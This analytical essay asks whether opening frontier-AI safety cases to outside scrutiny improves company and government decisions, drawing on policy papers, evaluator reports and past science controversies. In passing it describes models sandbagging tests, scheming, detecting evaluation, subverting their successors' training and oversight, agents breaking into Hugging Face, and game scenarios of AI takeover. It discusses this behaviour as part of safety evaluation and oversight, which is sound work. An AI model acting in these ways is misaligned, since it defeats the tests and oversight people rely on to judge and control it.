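# Whether opening AI safety cases to outside scrutiny improves company and government decisions

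## What a safety case is and who gets to read it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades. Since 2024, researchers, government institutes and a few companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models make most of the decisions about training, using and releasing them, and a safety case records the reasons for such a decision so that others can check them.

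People disagree about who should read a safety case. Some want companies to publish their arguments. Others would rather have a few trusted experts read them in confidence, because the details could help attackers or competitors. A third group wants companies to publish evidence of risk and put less weight on arguments for safety. The underlying practical question is whether companies and governments make better decisions about powerful AI when people outside the developer can examine and criticise the case for its safety.

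### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that a safety case has to explain why a company's tests and practices, taken together, mean that its system does not pose an unacceptable risk. Listing the tests or showing that the company followed good practice is not enough. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

A safety case has three parts. Claims are statements about the world, such as "this model cannot help a novice break into a power station". Evidence is anything that bears on the claims, such as test scores, expert opinion or development logs. The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to claims, and narrow claims to broad ones. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues ask for the same three parts in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK government's AI Security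 Institute, and want the main claim to define "safe" precisely. The 2024 paper adds scope, because a case holds only under stated conditions, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

A safety case is laid out as a tree, with one broad claim at the top and test results at the bottom. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its tree mainly through decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a broad claim into smaller ones. Substitution replaces a claim about something hard to test with a claim about something similar that a tester can measure. Decomposition assumes that the smaller claims leave nothing out, and substitution assumes that the thing measured resembles the thing it stands in for. Critics will usually examine these assumptions first.

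A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company wants to offer a small, cheap model through a public chat service. It worries that a person with no technical training might use the model to hack into a town's water plant and shut it down. The company argues that the model cannot cause this harm because it cannot find and exploit software flaws. Following the template by Goemans and colleagues, the company starts with the harm, identifies the ability it requires, chooses practice tasks that stand in for that ability, and then cites the model's scores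 on those tasks.

| Step in the argument | Defeater |
|---|---|
| A novice can shut down the plant only if the model finds and exploits a flaw in the plant's software. | The novice asks the model for a convincing email and tricks an employee into giving up a password. |
| A model with that ability would solve many of 40 practice hacking exercises. | The exercises use modern web software. The plant runs old industrial software with easier flaws. |
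| The model solved 2 of the 40, where trainee security staff solve about 15. | A fault in the test set-up cut the model off from its tools, or the model scored low deliberately ("sandbagging"). |
| The public will get a model with the same abilities as the one in the test. | A month after release, users connect the model to much better hacking tools. |

The email trick is an undercutting defeater because the water plant would still be at risk even if the model failed every exercise. The broken test set-up undermines the evidence. A rebutting defeater would be more direct, such as an untrained volunteer using the model to take over a replica of the plant.

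All four steps have to hold, so small doubts add up. A reader who is 95% sure of each step, and whose doubts are independent, can be only about 81% sure of the whole argument (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81). This limits what the argument can establish by itself, though it doesn't imply a 19% chance of disaster, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An argument whose steps are each 95% certain comes nowhere near showing that the risk is below that level. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a numerical threshold because, they say, it would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet supply.

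The water-plant case is an inability argument, the simplest type. Two other types assume that the model has the dangerous ability. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even though it could do otherwise. Companies will increasingly need these arguments as inability gets harder to show. In a report on sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed one of its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards or analysis. The company added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

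### Where the practice came from

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, industries like energy and transport had mostly assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, many people concluded that an operator could obey every rule without thinking through how its plant might fail. The safety case spread to offshore oil and gas, railways and defence as the alternative. The UK Ministry of Defence now requires one for all the equipment it buys.

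Safety cases spread to AI in 2024. Papers by Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed them for frontier models, the UK AI Safety Institute started a research programme on them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, think that much was lost when AI developers adopted the safety case. In aerospace or nuclear power, work on the safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the machine is scrapped. AI safety cases mostly appear at the end, when a company has a finished model and wants to know whether it can release it. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and that a model that merely did nothing bad in testing has no such history. They also found a gap in the template by Goemans and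 colleagues, where a claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

The objection seems right, though limited, and the people who write AI safety cases concede a good part of it. Researchers at the UK institute say that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so nobody can write a full and correct case. Even in older industries, Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review.

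### Risk reports and system cards

Readers easily confuse safety cases with other safety documents that AI companies publish. A system card is released with a model and reports its test results. A risk report presents the evidence for and against serious risk at a company, and it need not conclude that things are safe. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* says a risk report should include incidents, times the company broke its own commitments, interviews with employees about their worries, and places where the evidence is too thin to rule out a risk.

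In the water-plant example, the system card would include the score of 2 out of 40. The risk report would also include the score, and would add that the test tools crashed twice and that one engineer distrusts the result. In the safety case, the company would use the score to argue that it may release the model.

Real documents don't always fit these categories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, commits it to a risk report every three to six months, regardless of model releases. Each report must state the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This makes the reports much closer to a safety case than Redwood Research's version, which may leave the level of risk open. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026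 report and treated it as an argument, which it largely was. A document's label is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains reasoning that a critic can challenge.

### Steps of openness

**Company staff only.** Under Anthropic's policy, company experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and the board hears about these reports every quarter. Employees know a great deal and can object early, but their objections go mostly to the people whose decision they are questioning.

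A company can show its safety case to a regulator in confidence. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the regulator must approve an operator's safety case before the operator can get a licence to build or run a plant or line. The regulator can therefore act on its own objections, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did its job well, as Buhl and colleagues note. They also describe a milder arrangement in which AI companies must submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to stop them, so its objections are only advice. California and the European Union already have disclosure laws for frontier AI, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with them. The framework describes OpenAI's procedures but does not contain a safety case for any particular model.

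**A reviewer hired under a nondisclosure agreement** can protect a company against what OpenAI, explaining its use of outside testers, calls "self-confirmation". The reviewer raises objections with the company, and the contract determines whether anyone else learns of them. These contracts differ a lot. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked AI companies which publication terms applied to their outside evaluators. The options included letting evaluators publish without company approval once the model is out, letting them publish after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted the text, and having the company review the findings and publish them itself.

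The newest arrangement is **an embedded evaluator who may publish**. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access close to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company cannot veto the conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside OpenAI. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' training and oversight. Apollo Research's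 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the team can tell the public what conditions it worked under and what limits it met.

An embedded evaluator can raise objections with the company privately and also publish them. The public gets the evaluator's conclusions but has to take much of the evidence on trust. METR had tried something similar earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) addressed the problem of trust by stating that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

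**A redacted public version** lets anyone object to the parts they can see. Under its policy, Anthropic may redact text for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. A full external review is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public text could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes clear that Anthropic itself judges whether a report is that heavily redacted. The reviewer gets a nearly complete text and has 30 days to comment in public, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

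Under the current policy, any formal outside objection normally arrives after the decision it concerns. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive it next, and the external reviewer gets it within a week of that. Executives may receive some informal outside comments earlier, and the company says it would like to complete the full external review before the board's review.

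**A company can publish its full safety case, with data that outsiders can re-analyse.** Google DeepMind came fairly close with its 2025 case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It released the argument and the tests, but not the hazard analyses that external reviewers wanted to see (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the most open arrangement, in which anyone may see whatever a company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Full publication lets anyone object with results of their own, but nobody has a duty to answer.

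Moving along this scale changes how many people can read a case, but not always how much they can see. An embedded evaluator may know far more about a model than any reader of the redacted report. Whether the number of readers or their level of access matters more depends on the defeater. Anyone who reads the water-plant argument can think of the trick email, and having more readers makes it more likely that someone will. To notice that the test tools crashed, a reader needs the test records. A plan to connect the model to better tools next month may exist only in the company's internal messages, where an employee or an embedded evaluator could find it but a member of the public could not.

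### The decisions at stake and what would improve them

Outside criticism could affect five decisions. A company decides whether to keep training a model, whether to use it internally, whether to release it, and whether to restrict it later if something goes wrong. A government may be able to block the model.

Most of the literature concentrates on release. The stakes depend heavily on the form of release, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Internal use gets less attention and may start well before outsiders know that the model exists. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has publicly analysed before. Outsiders can criticise that analysis,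 but only after the use has begun. An old safety case can help most directly with decisions to restrict a model. If somebody posts a way around the model's safeguards on social media, the staff who respond can check whether the case allowed for it.

A decision process improves if it approves unsafe systems less often, without blocking safe ones much more often or causing too much delay. In a made-up example, 10 of 100 models are unsafe. A company deciding alone approves 6 of the unsafe models and holds back 3 of the safe ones. With outside reviewers, it approves 3 unsafe models and holds back 5 safe ones. If holding back a safe model does 1 unit of damage and approving an unsafe one does 20, the reviewers prevent 3 × 20 = 60 units of damage and add 2, a net reduction of 58. Decisions therefore improve overall if the delay does less than 58 units of damage, or 0.58 per model. If the reviewers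 were so cautious that the company held back 65 safe models, they would add 62 units of damage, and the decisions would be worse even with no delay.

The result depends heavily on the factor of 20, and people who disagree about AI risk would choose very different numbers. They would also disagree about which models count as unsafe, because how much risk is acceptable is a question of values that tests can't settle. Nobody can observe the true count, either. Catastrophes are rare, so a company that approves a dangerous model will usually avoid one for a while and appear to have chosen well. Anyone judging whether scrutiny helps has to rely on indirect signs: whether critics find real errors, whether decision-makers hear about them in time, and whether they then act differently.

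Buhl and colleagues list building trust with users and governments and informing major decisions as separate purposes of a safety case, and a case can serve one without the other. A company might publish a polished case that reassures its readers, then release the same model it would have released anyway. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Or a reviewer might find a hole in the argument and the company might delay the release to fix it, which is a better decision, but the headlines could leave the public more worried than before. Anthropic says in its policy that it wants reviewers' judgments to carry weight with the public and with its own employees. Employees can take a criticism straight to the people who decide, while the public's opinion makes a difference only if it reaches somebody with power over the company.

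## The case for opening safety cases to everyone

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about how governments could manage the arrival of AI that is smarter than people in every way, makes the most ambitious proposal for public scrutiny. Their group, the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and make nearly all frontier AI research public. Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of anything like this deal at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with him. He thinks the openness is probably the least likely part. But most of their argument for openness would apply to a safety case that a company wrote now, without any deal.

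In October 2024, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more limited proposal with Dean Ball, a policy analyst. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had recently vetoed, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) set out what they could agree on. They wanted frontier companies to publish their safety cases, with redactions to protect intellectual property, so that scientists and the public could evaluate them and send feedback. No regulator would have to approve the cases. Companies would also announce when a model first reached a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and protect whistleblowers. In April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argued that secrecy would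 make it more likely that people lose control of AI or that a few people gain too much power through it. The 2026 plan would also let outsiders see the research behind a safety case.

### What outsiders could see

Under the proposal, called "total research transparency", each research data centre would keep two internal databases. The first would hold material that nobody, including the company's own staff, may look at directly: the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its internal activations, some of the training settings, and much of the training data. The second would hold everything else, such as code, experiment logs, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request anything in the second database, and anything released would also go into a free public archive.

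To stop thieves from stealing the weights, the outgoing connection would carry only about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks, even if nobody else used the connection. Users would bid for the capacity at auction.

Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the data centre and run experiments on half-trained models. For a safety case, these experiments matter more than the reading. A critic of the water-plant argument could rerun the 40 hacking exercises with working tools to find out whether the crashes had lowered the model's score. Conversations with ordinary customers would stay private, in separate data centres.

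"Total" is somewhat exaggerated. In the comments on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to one of the plan's critics, an author conceded that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could audit it fully. One commenter would rather have the weights than the code and data, because more of today's techniques for examining a model's inner workings need only the weights.

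The authors also describe a more modest option, filtered transparency, in which researchers and government auditors would work inside a security boundary and the public would get redacted reports. How well the public could discuss a safety case would depend on what was redacted. The authors disagree about whether this would be enough. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but that he doesn't trust the auditors. In the same discussion of Krier's criticism, an author wrote that total transparency is not a "load bearing" part of the plan.

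### Why publication might improve decisions

The main reason given for openness is that people will analyse safety cases better if outside researchers and the public can criticise them. The premises are that a few officials will make the important decisions, that the only experts who know enough to advise them work for the companies, that those experts have a conflict of interest, that a wider circle of experts would give better advice, and that full publication would improve the advice further.

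The officials in the scenario have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to build, which new designs to allow, and which safety research is worth doing when it also makes models more capable. Publication wouldn't increase the number of officials making these decisions. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique that welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI, objects that the plan has no procedure for governments to reach a joint decision based on what they see. In the scenario, a training practice is off limits once most nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. Kokotajlo replied that he would gladly accept a better procedure, and that openness followed by bargaining would still improve on the present. He is probably right that bargaining goes better when governments are informed. But the premises explain only how officials could get better advice, not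 why they would take it.

*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* argues in part that courts and voters would be watching regulators. The US government can already use export controls to keep a company from releasing a model, but the paper notes that the public cannot see how officials reached such a decision, or whether the model was any more dangerous than its competitors. If the research records were open, a judge could more easily tell whether a regulator was biased or a company simply disliked a fair decision.

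The claim that only company staff know enough was truer in July 2026, when the plan came out, than it was by the end of the year. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI now learn a great deal about unreleased models without working for either company. But there are very few of them, and secrecy restricts their work. When METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report*, it had to decide on its questions in advance and connect each one clearly to the risk of misalignment, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had sent. Once the redactions were finished and the group could talk to more of its peers, considerations came up that it had not thought of. This is one organisation's recollection, but advocates of openness predict this effect, and the people in the group were already experts.

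Company experts have salaries, shares and careers that depend on releasing models, but outsiders have ties too. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the evaluator got 6% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. People who have warned about AI for years also have reputations to protect. These ties are a bigger problem for a hand-picked panel than for publication, because readers who can check the reasoning and rerun the tests have less need to know who funds the critic.

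The authors would first bring in academics and rival companies to review safety cases. A rival has good reason to report that a competitor is being reckless, but much less reason to report a danger that its own models share, since that could lead to regulation of the whole industry. It may also exaggerate a competitor's faults. Governments, for their part, could choose the wrong academics. The authors acknowledge the bias that companies share and the difficulty of choosing academics, and treat both as reasons to publish safety cases to everyone.

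Once the material is public, nobody has to choose the critics, and officials can draw on many groups' analyses of the same evidence. But somebody still has to read those analyses, and an official who can't judge a safety case may be no better at judging forty conflicting critiques. Publication might also distort the research, and the authors worry about "safety theater", in which companies avoid tests that could embarrass them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready for outsiders to verify safety claims at all.

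*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* expects many of the published algorithms to reach secret AI projects, and accepts this because it considers bad regulation a greater worry. The modelling it quotes gives a secret project about a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then. Someone who thinks secret projects are much more dangerous than this modelling suggests, or that regulators would do nearly as well with a few good auditors, should reject total transparency even if all five premises are true.

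The case for openness has little direct evidence that it leads to better decisions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In one, the governments limited computing power without being able to see what companies used it for. Few people could work with the models, so safety research made little progress. Then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over. Something similar happened in about one other game. The games can help spot ways things could go wrong, but the players' beliefs largely determine the result, and in this case the tight limits on computing power also slowed the research. Kokotajlo thinks that even with full transparency, the most likely way for the plan to fail is that regulators approve dangerous AI because they believe it is safe, especially in the first years.

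### When the argument itself may be wrong

A different argument for scrutiny starts with the safety case and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's reasoning is sound. A reader who wants the actual risk has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

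P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a company claims a risk of 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The first term of the formula is just under 1 in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument has a serious flaw.

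If the company produced a new calculation that cut the claimed risk to 1 in a billion, but was just as likely to have a flaw, the total risk would only fall to about 10 in a million. A review can lower the total more. If reviewers would catch half of all serious flaws and they find none, the chance of a flaw drops from 1% to about 0.5%, and the total risk drops to about 6 in a million. The review gives the reader better reason to trust the argument, though it doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

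Retraction rates are one way to check whether 1% is a fair guess. Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers, where the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, which implies that many flawed papers survive for lack of scrutiny. Retractions also undercount errors, since an argument can be wrong without anyone retracting it. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One paper on the safety of particle colliders took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk was below 2 in a billion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the paper's risk figure.

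For AI, 1% doubt is probably too low. A careful reader of the water-plant argument still had 19% doubt, and the formula then gives a risk of about 190 in a million.

The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests that when an argument turns out to be flawed, readers should move back towards what they believed before reading it. If an election forecast gives one candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and turns out to have a flaw, the reader should move back towards 50–50. For AI, people's starting estimates of the risk differ widely. Someone who would have put the risk at 10% without the safety case should put the total risk at about 1,000 in a million, even if the chance of a flaw is only 1%. Someone who would have put it at 1 in a million still gets 1 in a million, and has little reason to pay for a review.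 Much of the disagreement about how much scrutiny safety cases need may be disagreement about this starting estimate.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims, but they argue that when the claimed risk is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. They also argue that their formula wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of any way it could, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous.

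The formula matters most when somebody claims that a risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of odds below 10<sup>-40</sup> of a disaster from black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A court can learn almost nothing from that number, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly greater. If a report puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes the total. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The formula is therefore a strong reason to scrutinise a safety case that claims to meet the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million a year, but a weak reason to scrutinise a report that estimates a substantial risk.

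### How much more reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a serious flaw. If ten reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one catches it about 89% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to all ten, perhaps because they trained in the same field and make the same assumptions. If they still catch 89% of the other flaws, they catch about 62% overall. Adding more reviewers like them can't raise that above 70%.

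The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the risk before any review was 11 in a million.

| Reviewers | Chance of catching a serious flaw | Risk if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 9.0 in a million |
| Ten, no shared blind spot | 89% | 2.1 in a million |
| Ten, all blind to the same 30% of flaws | 62% | 4.8 in a million |
| Twenty, all blind to the same 30% | 69% | 4.1 in a million |
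| Ten with the blind spot, plus one newcomer without it | 70% | 4.0 in a million |

One newcomer who has a 20% chance of catching any given flaw, including those the original reviewers can't see, helps slightly more than ten extra reviewers of the original kind. But the newcomer has to be competent, because one with a 10% chance would help only about as much as three.

The numbers are invented, but experts do share blind spots. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They were among the best physicists available and knew that lives depended on the answer. Open publication doesn't eliminate shared blind spots either. Ord and colleagues recall that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years. They also describe a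 bug in a basic search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java, which went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very long lists.

A case from particle physics shows what people with a different background can contribute. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might turn the Earth into a strange form of matter. Part of the argument for its safety was that natural cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, noticed a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the Earth intact whether such disasters were impossible or common. Tegmark and Bostrom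 corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion a year.

Advocates of openness can fairly cite this case, since the experts behind the safety report missed the flaw and a philosopher helped find it. The case is less useful as evidence about whether openness improves decisions, because the criticism came five years late and the corrected figure was a reason to keep the collider running.

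Ord and colleagues sort flaws into bad theories, bad models and bad calculations, and different people are likely to notice each kind. In the water-plant case, the theory is that an attacker has to exploit a software flaw, but a fraud investigator might immediately think of the trick email. The model is that the practice exercises resemble the plant's software, which an engineer who maintains old industrial equipment could check in an afternoon. The calculation is the score of 2 out of 40, and a programmer with the test logs could see that the tools had crashed. Three more specialists in AI testing might find only the problem with the score.

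More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of raising a convincing but wrong objection, ten reviewers have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, and a hundred are almost certain to. Someone with enough time and knowledge has to sort the good objections from the bad. If nobody does, officials may delay safe models or learn to ignore critics altogether.

A company could do all of this arithmetic without publishing anything. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a red team argue for the danger while a blue team tries to assess it objectively. A company could arrange both in private, and could invite the fraud investigator too. It could also support its conclusion with several independent arguments, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that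 any that didn't probably couldn't lose their electric charge in the way a disaster would require. If both arguments failed, they said, the long lives of certain dense stars still ruled out black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly.

Publication can bring in critics whom nobody thought to invite. A company chooses reviewers based on what it thinks could go wrong, so if it has never considered trick emails, it has no reason to call a fraud investigator. A regulator choosing a panel may make the same mistake. Reaching these uninvited critics seems to me a better reason for public scrutiny than the number of readers, but it works only if someone with the relevant expertise happens to read the case and the published version has enough detail to show the flaw.

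## The case for confidential review by trusted experts

The public can criticise only what a company publishes, and companies leave a lot out. Supporters of confidential review would give a few qualified outsiders the unpublished material, let them question staff and examine models still in training, and have them report their conclusions publicly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone cannot show people how far to trust a frontier company, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

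### What access reveals

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company, including whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model may detect that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour hard to interpret.

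Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so Apollo says testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who does the evaluation.

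An example with invented numbers shows how much access could matter. Suppose that 60% of the serious flaws in safety cases show up only in internal records. A large crowd that reads the redacted text and catches 95% of the flaws visible there would find 38% of the total, and even a larger crowd couldn't find more than 40%. Suppose also that three reviewers with full access each have a 40% chance of catching any given flaw. If they work independently, at least one of them catches it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

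With different numbers, the crowd can catch more flaws than the reviewers. If only 10% of flaws are hidden in internal records, the crowd catches more than 85%. If the three reviewers share a blind spot covering 30% of flaws, they catch only 55%. These examples also give no reason to keep the redacted version private, since the crowd and the reviewers together would catch about 87% of flaws in the first example.

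### What publication can cost

A company could give the public the same information as the reviewers by publishing its internal records, which is roughly what Kokotajlo and his coauthors want. Anthropic says it can't do this because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Publishing an honest safety case could be especially useful to attackers. To argue that its safeguards would stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, a company has to describe the attacks it tried, which of them came closest to working, and what its monitoring might miss.

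Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012 over bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work.

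The panel, which had read the full papers, wanted nearly everyone else to see only redacted versions. Other scientists objected that people watching for dangerous strains in the wild needed to know which mutations to look for. Officials considered sending the full details only to people with a legitimate need for them, but nobody could set up a workable system in time. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The panel met again in March, read revised papers and heard new information, including that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. It then reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

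Both sides can cite this episode. Six of the 18 experts who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed publishing it in full, and nobody can take back a published method. No misuse of the papers has come to light, but even if the six were right, a rare disaster would probably not have happened yet. On the other hand, the panel changed its mind after hearing from outsiders, and its original redactions would have kept useful information from people defending against the disease. For AI, the practical lesson is to set up the restricted channel before anyone needs it, because the panel's middle option failed largely for lack of one.

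Leaks to rivals are the other main drawback. Kokotajlo and his coauthors, who favour openness, estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency, where the public gets redacted reports, and 14% under strict secrecy, where researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with the outside world. The figure for total transparency is below 100% partly because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay in the closed database. They call these very rough guesses and say that they are not security experts.

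If the guesses are even roughly right, redacting reports protects less than companies might hope. It cuts the leak by 20 percentage points, but nearly half of the progress still gets out, mainly through what researchers remember when they leave the site. However, the estimates cover a company's whole research programme. A safety case contains only a small part of it, so publishing one should leak much less.

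Confidential review carries its own security risk because every reviewer is another possible source of leaks. To guard against this, METR (2026) said in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

In August METR (2026) disclosed two near misses from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, through an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to an AI company's service, and used about $600,000 of credit over three weeks. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, and because the AI company had given them the credit for free, no bill or spending limit alerted them.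 The key gave access only to public models.

The second incident posed a greater risk to confidential information. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and sent its staff fraudulent messages. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive AI model output. The attackers tried the exposed entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything private. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty for the report. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

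An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target, and the incidents are a good argument for having reviewers work on the company's premises and equipment. They also slightly support open scrutiny, because the person who found the security flaw in METR's database was a stranger whom nobody had asked to look.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

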